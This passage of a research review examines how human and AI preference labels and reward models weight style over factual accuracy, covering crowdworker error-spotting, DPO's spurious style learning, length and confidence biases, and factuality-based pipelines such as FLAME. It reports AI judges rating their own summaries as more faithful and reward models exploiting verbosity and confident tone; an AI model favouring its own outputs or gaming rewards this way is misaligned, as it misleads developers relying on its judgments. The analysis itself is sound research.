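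The authors' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48 to 60 texts per instruction, so the apparent rise in real errors from cautious to authoritative texts may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the growth in the crowdworkers' underestimate from about 5 points to 22, since a rough 95 percent interval for that 17-point difference runs from 2 to 32 points. The authors also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased. The crowd figures mostly reflect the majority view of several workers, so a worker may have spotted an error but been outvoted.

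Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall ratings, at 0.68. It may not cause them, since better answers may simply sound more confident. But if it does, a confident false answer gets a higher rating both because readers like the tone and because they overlook the error.

The crowdworkers who checked for errors also gave overall ratings, and these were more closely related to the errors than the other group's ratings. Developers might therefore partly remedy the undercounting by asking people to look for errors before they choose, so that the labels give more weight to facts.

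### Hallucinated facts in OpenAI's comparisons

Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) seem to have found the opposite in *DecipherPref*. They analysed 5,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from a collection of human judgements that OpenAI released, and the least favoured feature was having many hallucinated facts.

GPT-4 split each summary into short facts, checked each fact against the post and judged qualities such as fluency. This gave each summary a list of features, such as "fluent" or "two hallucinated facts". When people preferred one summary to another, every feature that only the winner had counted as beating every feature that only the loser had. The Bradley-Terry model then used these wins and losses to estimate each feature's strength.

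| Feature of the summary | Strength |
|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.0742 |
| Clear and unambiguous | 0.0591 |
| Fluent | 0.0428 |
| No hallucinated facts | 0.0377 |
| Two hallucinated facts | 0.0142 |
| More than two hallucinated facts | 0.0067 |

Under this model, "no hallucinated facts" beats "more than two" with a probability of 0.0377 / (0.0377 + 0.0067), or 85 percent. However, "no hallucinated facts" loses to "serves the same purpose" 66 percent of the time and ranks only seventh among the favoured features. Having a single hallucinated fact ranks in neither the top ten nor the bottom ten. In a smaller set of news summaries, being in the longest quarter beats having no hallucinated facts 75 percent of the time.

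These strengths don't show what caused people's choices. A poor summary often has several faults, and the method attributes the loss to all of them. Hu and colleagues note that clear, fluent summaries also tended to have fewer hallucinations. GPT-4 found the hallucinations, with 89 percent accuracy in a manual check, so the people who made the choices may not have noticed them.

The two studies are compatible if people penalise the errors they notice but notice few of them. Suppose a reader has a 20 percent chance of noticing any given error, independently of the others. The chance of noticing at least one is then 36 percent for a summary with two errors and 67 percent for a summary with five. Summaries with many invented details would often lose, while a single false date would usually go unnoticed. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise summaries with many errors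 but learn very little about isolated ones.

### Pairs on which labellers agree

A third analysis of OpenAI's comparisons tested reward models directly. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) selected four sets of 2,000 human-labelled pairs by how much the annotators agreed. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set, then compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries.

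The table gives Kendall rank correlations, which are 1 if the reward model orders the summaries exactly as the experts did and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The paper calls faithfulness "consistency".

| Agreement in the training pairs | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range from low to high | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
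| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model trained on pairs with a range of agreement predicted held-out human preferences most accurately, but the scores from the model trained on high-agreement pairs tracked the experts' faithfulness ratings more than twice as closely. A developer who chose by preference accuracy alone would have picked a model that was much worse at recognising faithful summaries.

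Gooding and Mansoor argue that annotators agree most when one summary is clearly better. Some of those clear differences may be obvious factual errors, while the choice between closer pairs may depend on organisation or content selection. That would explain the pattern, but they didn't examine the pairs to check.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The random sample had nearly the same spread of agreement as the second set, yet its correlation with faithfulness was 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the second set. Much of that gap may therefore come from which pairs were in each set or from chance in training. The paper reports no repeated runs.

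The paper suggests letting models label the pairs with obvious differences and saving people's time for the close ones. It doesn't test this.

### What a judge can detect without the source

AI judges can read answers in full, but they can check them only against what they are given or already know. Suppose a leaflet says that a bridge opened in 1932 and cost £6 million. One answer says, "The bridge opened in 1932." The other says, "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million." A judge that has the leaflet can find the error, but one that sees only the two answers may well prefer the second for its extra detail, unless it happens to know the true cost.

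| Error | Judge sees only the answers | Judge also has the source |
|---|---|---|
| The answers give different dates | Can see the conflict, but needs its own knowledge to settle it | Can tell which date the source gives |
| Only one answer gives a price, and it is wrong | Can catch it only from its own knowledge | Can catch it |
| Both answers give the same wrong date | Can catch it only from its own knowledge | Can catch it, but a label that picks a winner can't record it |
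| An answer repeats a false claim from the source | May penalise the answer for being faithful | Can see that the answer is faithful |

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives the judge different information for different questions. For the "pairwise" score, the judge sees the question and both answers and rates, from 0 to 1, how well the rejected answer agrees with the chosen one on the facts. This suits questions about a single fact, such as a name or a date, because a correct chosen answer contains everything the judge needs. For the "context-grounded" score, the judge also sees the document and rates the rejected answer's accuracy against it. This catches errors in details that the chosen answer leaves out.

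The second score includes a correction for vague answers:

```
score = judge's accuracy rating · min(1, v_rejected / v_chosen)

v = share of an answer's words that lie in runs of three or more
    consecutive words copied from the document
```

If the judge rates the rejected answer 0.8 but v is 0.1 for that answer and 0.4 for the chosen one, the score falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The correction is meant to lower the scores of generic answers that use nothing from the document, but it would also lower the score of an accurate answer that paraphrases the document.

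### AI judges and claim checkers on the same summaries

Even with access to the source, a judge may rank summaries by something other than factual accuracy. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) provides a way to check this. It compares human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets ranging from Chinese novels to European Union law.

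Crowdworkers judged the summaries of 1,820 documents, and the same five models judged those of 11,499. Both groups had the source documents, scored the summaries for faithfulness, informativeness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked them overall. The main results exclude each model's judgments of its own summaries.

Depending on the model, people preferred the human summary to the model's in 66 to 90 percent of comparisons, and the AI judges preferred it in 70 to 95 percent. Four claim checkers also gave the human summaries higher scores, by an average of 4 to 13 percentage points, when they could use both the source and web pages. All four ran on GPT-5.4, one of the systems being compared, but the human summaries scored higher than GPT-5.4's own.

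In this study, overall preference and factual accuracy favoured the same side, even though crowdworkers found GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries more coherent than the human ones. This may not hold for ordinary preference labels. The crowdworkers had passed a test against expert ratings, which 620 of 787 candidates failed, and they had to consider faithfulness separately, which may have increased its influence on their rankings.

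The judges and the claim checkers disagreed on SciNews, a dataset of news articles that explain research papers. When the checkers could use only the paper, they found support for 69 percent of the claims in the human summaries and 74 percent of those in the model summaries. But the AI judges, which also had the paper, rated the human summaries as more faithful.

Liu and colleagues attribute the low human score to accurate background that journalists add for general readers, because the score recovered when the checkers could search the web. Such additions are factual but, strictly speaking, not faithful. A judge's faithfulness grade therefore differs from a count of unsupported claims, and labels based on that grade could teach a reward model to accept outside information.

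### Judges grading their own summaries

Many synthetic datasets use a judge from the same family as one of the models that wrote the answers. When Liu and colleagues put each model's verdicts on its own summaries back in, the human lead over Claude in faithfulness fell from 0.49 to 0.26 on the five-point scale. The first figure averages four judges and the second averages five, so Claude's own verdict can be worked out:

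```
5 · 0.26 − 4 · 0.49 = −0.66
```

Claude therefore rated its own summaries about 0.66 points more faithful than the human ones, while the other four judges favoured the human summaries by 0.49 points on average. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen also rated their own summaries as more faithful than the human ones, but Kimi did not.

Liu and colleagues emphasise the effect on coherence and conciseness, where a few overall results changed direction. But the average shift was largest for faithfulness, at 0.14 points compared with 0.08 for coherence. The human lead in faithfulness was large enough that the overall result did not change direction. A preference dataset with a single judge would have no other verdicts to outweigh the bias.

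### The opposite result from 2023

Liu and colleagues chose their paper's title as a reply to *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023), which had reached the opposite conclusion. Pu and colleagues' annotators preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to human-written ones in all five tasks. Annotators also checked GPT-4's summaries and the human ones against the source, using 50 documents per task, and found 43 hallucinated sentences in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in the human ones. Of those 151, 62 were in news summaries that combined several articles and 46 were in descriptions of computer code.

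One possible explanation is that checking summaries against the source alone penalises accurate background information. Pu and colleagues recorded what share of the hallucinations added something that was not in the source rather than contradicted it. Those shares imply that about 26 of GPT-4's hallucinations and 44 of the human ones were contradictions. The checking method may therefore account for much of the gap, but human summaries still had more contradictions, which can't be excused as background knowledge.

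The two studies used different models, documents, human summaries and annotators, so the rest of the conflict could have many causes. In both, however, the side that people preferred also had fewer unsupported claims in most of the source-only comparisons. Neither study shows people choosing the less accurate side overall, although an average over whole systems can hide many individual pairs where they did.

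### When AI labels inherit, worsen or improve on the human weighting

A judge that closely imitates people's overall preferences should give facts the same weight they do. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4, given the Reddit post, chose the same summary as the human labeller in 73 percent of pairs, and in 81 percent of those where the labeller was most confident. They had hallucination counts for the same pairs but didn't report whether GPT-4 and the labellers disagreed more when those counts differed, so their results don't show whether GPT-4 missed the same errors as the labellers. The agreement rates that Banerjee and colleagues reported for their summary judge have the same limitation.

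AI labels are likely to give facts even less weight if the judge lacks the source, is too weak to use it, or grades its own model's writing. In these studies, only the weak-judge case is supported by a training result. Song and colleagues gave a small judge the source, yet DPO on its grades reduced faithfulness. They had no matched human labels, so the result doesn't show that people would have done better. Liu and colleagues found self-preference in judges' ratings but didn't train a model on them. They also gave every judge the source, so their results can't show how much worse a judge does without it.

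AI labels could improve on human ones if a capable judge checks every claim against the source, because it would look for errors that a hurried reader misses. Song and colleagues found that a large judge's sentence-by-sentence labels made summaries more faithful, but they had no human labels for the same pairs. Lee and colleagues had both kinds of label, but their judge gave only an overall preference.

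## Why can training pick up style in place of facts?

A model can learn the wrong thing even from correct labels, because training strengthens any trait that is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, whether that is accuracy, brevity or bullet points. This is especially likely with synthetic pairs when different models write the two answers. In the Olmo 3 pairs, for example, the larger model always wrote the chosen answer, so any trait typical of its writing predicts the label as well as its accuracy does.

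*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyses how training can teach a simplified kind of policy an irrelevant feature. This can happen because the feature differs on average between chosen and rejected answers, or because it is correlated with a feature that matters. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) adds that this happens even with unlimited data and no wrong labels, and that it affects reinforcement learning from human feedback as well as DPO.

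### Why DPO pushes down correct answers

*Style-Debiased DPO* analyzes how an average difference in style between chosen and rejected answers affects DPO. Its experiments concern knowledge updating, not reward models. A policy is trained first on text about a set of documents, then with DPO to improve its recall of them. For each question, the chosen answer is a reference answer that another model wrote from the documents, and the rejected answer is the policy's own reply, with no judge comparing the two.

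This method is meant to suppress the policy's mistakes, but many of the policy's replies are correct. For example, one question is about how a character called Charlie responds emotionally to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The reference answer gives option C in 76 words. The policy's reply gives the same option in 116 words, but DPO still treats it as the worse answer.

The DPO loss depends on how far training has changed the policy's relative preference for the chosen answer, which the paper calls the margin:

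```
m = log[π(chosen) / π(rejected)] − log[π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)]

loss = −log σ(β · m)          σ = the sigmoid function
```

At the start, the policy and the reference are identical, so m is 0 for every pair and σ(0) is 1/2. The gradient of the loss is then

```
gradient = −(β/2) · average of [ ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) ]
```

The gradient, written ∇, is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the first step raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones. Every pair has the same weight in the average, whether or not its rejected answer is false.

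The same argument applies to an explicit reward model whose scores all start out about equal. Its scores replace the log-probabilities in the formula, and every pair again has equal weight. *Style-Debiased DPO* doesn't test this case, but *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* reports that reward models exploit features such as verbosity and an agreeable tone when these correlate with the labels.

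### Cancelling the style signal

The proposed remedy starts by splitting the margin of pair i into a factual part and a style part:

```
m_i ≈ F_i + S
```

S has no index because the method assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair. An AI judge then scores whether each rejected answer is factually correct. If it is wrong, the pair keeps the usual loss. If it is correct, the two answers differ only in style, and the method reverses the preference and gives the pair a weight w:

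```
rejected answer wrong:     loss = −log σ(β · m)
rejected answer correct:   loss = −w · log σ(−β · m)
```

Let p be the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong. Among N pairs, Np push the style in the usual direction with a strength of 1, and N(1 − p) push it in the opposite direction with a strength of w. The two sides balance when

```
N · p = w · N · (1 − p),   so   w = p / (1 − p)
```

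The paper illustrates this with five pairs, two with a factual difference and three that differ only in style. Here p is 2/5 and w is 2/3. If each pair contributes one unit of style, and each factual pair also contributes one unit of fact, the totals are as follows. The middle row shows the totals if the developer discarded the three style-only pairs.

| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Total style signal | Total factual signal |
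|---|---|---|
| Train as usual (standard DPO) | 5 | 2 |
| Discard | 2 | 2 |
| Reverse, with a weight of 2/3 | 2 − 3 · (2/3) = 0 | 2 |

Discarding the style-only pairs removes their style signal but not that of the two factual pairs, whose chosen answers also follow the reference style.

### When the cancellation fails

The result depends on the style difference being equal across pairs. If the difference were 1.5 units in each style-only pair, the total would be 2 − 3 · (2/3) · 1.5 = −1, and training would push the policy towards the style of the rejected answers.

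It also holds only for the first step, because the pairs no longer have equal influence once their margins differ. The team therefore limited how far training moved the policy by using a lower learning rate and early stopping.

The judge must also be accurate, because reversing a pair whose rejected answer is false makes that false answer more probable. In the multiple-choice pairs, the judge marked about 11 percent of rejected answers as wrong when it saw only the two answers, and about 33 percent when it also saw the source. The experiment used the version with the source, but the instructions for that version told the judge to consider nuance and key terms as well as factual correctness. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been correct but loosely worded. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human scores.

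Finally, a model can still learn style through its correlation with facts, even when the chosen and rejected answers match in style on average. Suppose that in half of the pairs the chosen answer has a factual advantage of 3 and is one unit longer than the rejected answer. In the other half, it has a factual advantage of 1 and is one unit shorter. The average length difference is zero, so the model learns nothing about length in the first training step.

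Once the model gives one point per unit of factual advantage, its scores differ by 3 in pairs where the chosen answer is longer and by 1 in pairs where it is shorter. One minus the probability of the label is then about 0.05 for the first group and 0.27 for the second. The pairs with a shorter chosen answer now have more influence on training, so the model starts to favour brevity.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues propose a different remedy, adding "ties" to the data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in style, with the winner picked at random. The style difference doesn't have to be the same in every pair, but random labels only reduce the learned preference for style without eliminating it. A tie also has no effect if the policy already gives both answers the same implicit reward. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, therefore select the ties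 with the most influence and achieve similar reductions with fewer ties.

Both remedies need a way to tell that two answers are equally good. A reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* accepts that tie training can't improve a model beyond the best available measure of quality. If the judge misses a false date, it will treat a factual difference as a difference in style.

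### Results on questions about stories

The first experiment used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The team trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on synthetic text about 265 of its articles, then on 52,582 preference pairs. The judge rated about two thirds of the rejected answers as factually correct. The test required the policy to answer 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions from memory.

Because rejected answers were longer in at least 98 percent of the pairs, the team also tested SamPO, a version of DPO that corrects for length. It calculates the reward from the same number of randomly selected tokens from each answer. The table compares runs with the same learning rate and random seed.

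| Preference training | Best accuracy during training | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Standard DPO | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| SamPO | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.2% | 58.0% |

With other settings, standard DPO's best accuracy ranged from 52.8 to 56.8 percent, so it never clearly beat the model without preference training. Correcting for length alone gained about 1 point, and the style-debiased version gained 3.

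Style-debiased DPO's advantage over SamPO is uncertain. Across three seeds, the method averaged 58.6 percent at its best checkpoint but 56.8 percent at the end of training, slightly below the 57.3 percent SamPO scored in a single run.

The paper's main test of the reversal is also weaker than it looks, because it changed the learning rate too. Removing the reversed pairs and raising the learning rate lowered the best accuracy from 59.2 to 55.8 percent. The full method reached only 56.6 percent at the higher learning rate, so the difference at the same learning rate is 0.8 points. A better comparison is standard DPO trained only on pairs with wrong rejected answers, at the lower learning rate. It reached 56.1 percent, about 3 points below the full method.

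The policy's style also changed. Its answers averaged 28 words before preference training and 200 at the best checkpoint, whereas SamPO's answers shrank to two words. The longer answers recall parts of the story before choosing an option, which may help the policy find the right one. Some of the improvement could therefore come from this change in style rather than from removing the influence of style.

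### Results on facts that change over time

AToKE tests whether a model can learn a new fact without losing the old one. For example, Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976, and the model must name the right club for each period. The team trained three models on 8,819 such cases, and gpt-5-mini judged both the training pairs and the final answers.

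| Base model | Rejected answers that were correct | No preference training | Standard DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 84.4% | 48.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 88.5% | 73.8% | 98.2% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 26.6% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 91.6% |

Standard DPO did the most damage where the largest share of rejected answers was correct, as the theory predicts. Three models are too few to establish the relationship, and each result comes from one seed. The tables include no length-corrected method, so they don't show how much of the damage came from length.

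Answer length can't explain the whole gain from style-debiased training, because Gemma's answers averaged 10 words both before and after it, while accuracy rose by 23 points. However, the rejected answer was correct in only about a quarter of Gemma's pairs, so standard DPO should have worked fairly well. The actual training loss also includes a penalty that keeps correct rejected answers from becoming less probable, and the team did not test how much this penalty contributed.

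The experiments measured factuality as recall of facts the policy had already studied. They didn't measure faithfulness to a supplied source or agreement with human preferences. TruthfulQA scores fell by 2.0 to 2.6 points in all four experiments compared with the same models before preference training, so better recall didn't make the policies more truthful in general.

### Length and expressed certainty

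Researchers have studied length more than any other style feature. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which reviews earlier work, answers grow longer during preference training because raters prefer long ones, and length accounts for much of the measured gain. Raters and reward models also favour lists, bold text, links and emojis.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) found some evidence of this in a policy model. In the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the internal features that preference training amplified most were mainly about style and document structure. The pattern was less obvious in the nine-billion-parameter version.

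In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five explicit reward models an incorrect answer to a school mathematics problem, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer each correct version to the incorrect answer equally often.

An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer about half the time at normal length, but much more often when it was padded. Several newer models showed the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

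The reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it included an expression of doubt. Human labels may contribute, since people also tend to rate assertive answers higher, but the experiment did not identify the cause.

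### A preference for particular generators

A reward model may also favour the style of particular language models. To test this, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers from 24 models and measured how probable each answer was according to a panel of ten models, some of which may also have written answers. They compared each panel model's estimate with the median for the other nine. A high estimate relative to that median means that the answer is unusually typical of that model. They then calculated the rank correlation between this relative value and the reward.

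For each reward model, the average size of the correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12. Squaring a correlation gives a rough measure of how much variation two quantities share, so the style of a typical panel model accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in reward ranks. For some panel models, the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, which corresponds to 4 to 16 percent.

Even these figures may overstate the effect of style. Answers typical of a strong model may score higher because they are better, and the analysis did not hold quality constant. It also combined answers to 2,400 different prompts, although a reward model's scores are meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. Some of the apparent effect could therefore come from topics that receive high scores and are also easy for a particular model to predict.

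AI judges respond to style too, so their labels can pass this preference on. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), rewriting answers in a humorous style reduced a measure of how much models prefer their own answers from 2.0 to 1.2 percent for Qwen2.5-72B and from 8.4 to 5.9 percent for the 7B version. Style therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of this self-preference. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that nine AI judges all gave higher ratings to cover letters that closely resembled the job advertisement and lower ratings to letters with more paragraphs.

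### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Developers usually correct these biases one at a time. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this can shift the policy towards other features that the reward model still overvalues. A length penalty shows how this could happen:

```
adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ · tokens / 100
```

Suppose a careful answer of 100 tokens scores 5, and a confident but wrong answer of 50 tokens scores 3. With a length penalty of λ = 8 per 100 tokens, the adjusted rewards are −3 and −1, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The penalty discourages useful qualifications as much as padding, and a reward model that gives lower scores to expressions of doubt won't correct for this.

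Lamparth and colleagues tested this penalty on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using reinforcement learning against an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They trained four policies at each of three values of λ. The table compares the averages with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
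| Probability that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change, so the policy hadn't obviously lost its knowledge. Reinforcement learning without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage.

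It is less clear that overconfidence caused the loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and the loss could also have come from the shorter responses, which leave a small model less room to work out an answer. Under either explanation the length correction harmed factuality, but only overconfidence would mean that one bias replaced another.

A standard test of the reward model could miss this damage because it uses a fixed set of answers, while the policy writes new ones during training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model, correction and test set can lead to different outcomes depending on the policy's starting point. The correction may succeed, succeed but strengthen another bias, replace one bias with another without any benefit, or overcorrect. No score calculated only from the fixed test set can distinguish these cases, even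 if the true quality of every answer in the set is known.

They also re-tested a published correction that estimates the relationship between length and reward and subtracts it. Across all prompts, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than the original. Best-of-N sampling chooses between answers to one prompt, so the lower correlation across all prompts could mislead a developer. On mathematics problems, the correction lowered best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points for one of the reward models.

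Researchers can detect such failures by training one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then comparing the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of bias correction, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. The corrections may still have worked, since ruling out substitution requires measuring every other relevant bias in the policy's answers.

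### Evidence that reward models use objective signals

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that reward models do poorly on pairs of texts that differ mainly in style, which suggests that they don't learn only style. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. The team removed texts with factual mistakes, serious grammar errors or clear violations of the prompt, as well as pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators then rated creativity, style and emotional effect.

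Four reward models that output a single score agreed with the annotators on an average of 52.7 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper contrasts this with accuracy of up to 95 percent on the original RewardBench and concludes that current training mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors.

Differences in length weaken that conclusion. The chosen English texts still averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so length remained a strong clue. A reward model that favoured long answers should have scored well above chance, while one that penalised them would have scored badly. Two of the four models are from an earlier generation of the Skywork series, and newer Skywork models penalised padding in Fein and colleagues' test. An overcorrected length bias could therefore explain some of the failure.

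Individual models also differed from the average. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6 percent on the 1,200 English pairs, well above chance. The English results for another model, built for mathematics, match those of a Skywork model to the last decimal in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. Leaving out one of the two rows would raise the average to 53.5 percent.

Models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better in some cases. The best of the three reached 81.8 percent on the English pairs and 73.3 percent on the Chinese ones, but another reached only 56.8 and 50.3 percent. The annotators' preferences were therefore at least partly predictable, and disagreement about taste can't fully explain the low scores of the ordinary reward models.

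The benchmark doesn't isolate factual accuracy, because the filtering also removed other flaws, and creative writing differs from the tasks in RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* gives more direct evidence, since reward models did far better than chance on its factuality test. But that test didn't match answers for style, so the scores don't show how often a reward model would choose the accurate answer if the inaccurate one had the style the model favours.

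## Can preference data be built so that facts decide the label?

Several teams have replaced the overall judgement behind each label with a factual score, and most report large gains in accuracy. An independent reproduction confirmed only some of these gains, and the AI models that judged overall quality often rated the more accurate answers lower. Nearly all the evidence concerns what trained policies write.

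### From entailment rewards to ranked pairs

In 2023, Paul Roit and colleagues trained summarisers by reinforcement learning with an entailment model's score as the reward, so a summary scored higher when its source supported it. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) reports that using a metric's raw score as the reward requires a large policy and a large metric. With smaller ones, the policy often lost abilities it had before training.

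Preference pairs offer a simpler route, because DPO needs only to know which answer scored higher. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people. It also wrote six answers to each of 900 medical questions. They scored the answers in two ways:

- FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia, and the answer's score is the share of claims with support.
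- The confidence score uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama answers it 20 times. The share of the most common reply is the claim's score, and the answer's score is the average over its claims.

They then compared each pair of answers to the same prompt and labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so 296 people give up to 13,320 pairs.

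The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer.

| Training | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct / incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat (human preferences) | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| DPO on FActScore pairs | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
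| DPO on confidence pairs | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Training on the FActScore pairs reduced errors without making the answers less informative. FActScore was used both to label the pairs and to test the models, but human raters also found that Llama 1 improved. They rated 58.2 percent of its biographical claims as correct before DPO and 84.6 percent after.

The effect on overall preference is less clear. For Llama 1, GPT-4 rated the answers less conversational than the fine-tuned model's on 31 of 40 questions, a difference only some users would mind. Tian and colleagues left open how to combine factual pairs with ordinary preference training.

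### Accurate answers that made a model less accurate

A developer could also produce accurate answers by letting the model look things up. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B in *FLAME*. The model wrote the chosen biographies using retrieved documents and the rejected ones from memory. The researchers trained it with DPO on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 others.

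| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, writing from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| No training, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| DPO, both answers from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, chosen answer with documents, rejected from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The chosen biographies in the last row were much more accurate on average than the rejected ones, so most of the labels were probably right. But training on this data added about 13 errors per biography. Lin and colleagues say this was probably because the chosen answers contained facts the model hadn't learned. DPO made the model more likely to write such details, and without the documents it generated made-up ones.

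Style may also have contributed, because one set-up generated every chosen answer and another generated every rejected one, as in the Olmo 3 pairs. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, a correct label did not help when the chosen answer contained information the policy had not learned.

### FLAME's separate pairs for facts

FLAME applies this lesson to a general assistant built on Llama 2 70B. It works as follows:

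1. A model sorts instructions into those that need a factual answer, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.
2. Supervised fine-tuning uses the model's own answers to the fact-seeking instructions and human-written answers to the rest.
3. The fine-tuned model writes four answers to each of about 20,000 new instructions and grades how well each one follows the instruction. The best and the worst become a preference pair.
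4. For fact-seeking instructions, a claim checker also measures the share of correct claims in the same four answers. The most and least accurate become a second pair.
5. DPO trains the policy on both kinds of pair with its usual loss.

Suppose the four answers about coffee have these scores:

| Answer | Correct claims | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 3.4 |
| B | 70% | 4.5 |
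| C | 60% | 3.0 |
| D | 40% | 3.6 |

The instruction pair is B over C, and the factual pair is A over D. FLAME discards a factual pair if the instruction-following scores of its two responses differ by more than 0.5. Here they differ by 0.2, so FLAME keeps the pair. If A had scored 3.0, the difference would be 0.6 and FLAME would discard it.

This rule prevents the factual pairs from training the policy to be unhelpful. But it also removes the pairs where accuracy and helpfulness conflict most, which are the ones where a factual label would make the most difference.

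Lin and colleagues report that FLAME's biographies scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than those from the standard pipeline, which used the same base model and ordinary DPO. On general instructions, GPT-4 Turbo preferred FLAME's answers 51.2 percent of the time. These figures suggest that the gain in accuracy did not make FLAME's answers less preferred.

### FLAME in an independent test

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt both pipelines at the same size. The loss from ordinary DPO described earlier comes from this experiment, and the full results include a comparison with FLAME.

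| Training | FActScore, published | FActScore, reproduced | Win rate against standard pipeline, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 | 26.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO (standard pipeline) | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0% |
| FLAME fine-tuning | 49.5 | 54.6 | 19.3% |
| FLAME fine-tuning and DPO | 47.9 | 54.2 | 37.7% |

FLAME again produced more accurate biographies than the standard pipeline, but its lead was 2.6 points instead of 5.6, and its win rate was 37.7 percent instead of 51.2. FLAME's responses were therefore more accurate than those from ordinary DPO but preferred less often.

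The table also shows that FLAME's preference pairs never raised accuracy. DPO with FLAME's pairs lowered FActScore by 1.6 points in the original experiment and 0.4 in the reproduction, while ordinary DPO lowered it by 2.4 and 2.3. The factual pairs seem to have made the drop smaller.

After supervised fine-tuning, 4.8 of the 5.6 points were already present in the original experiment, but only 0.7 of the 2.6 were in the reproduction. The two DPO runs started from different models, so comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs.

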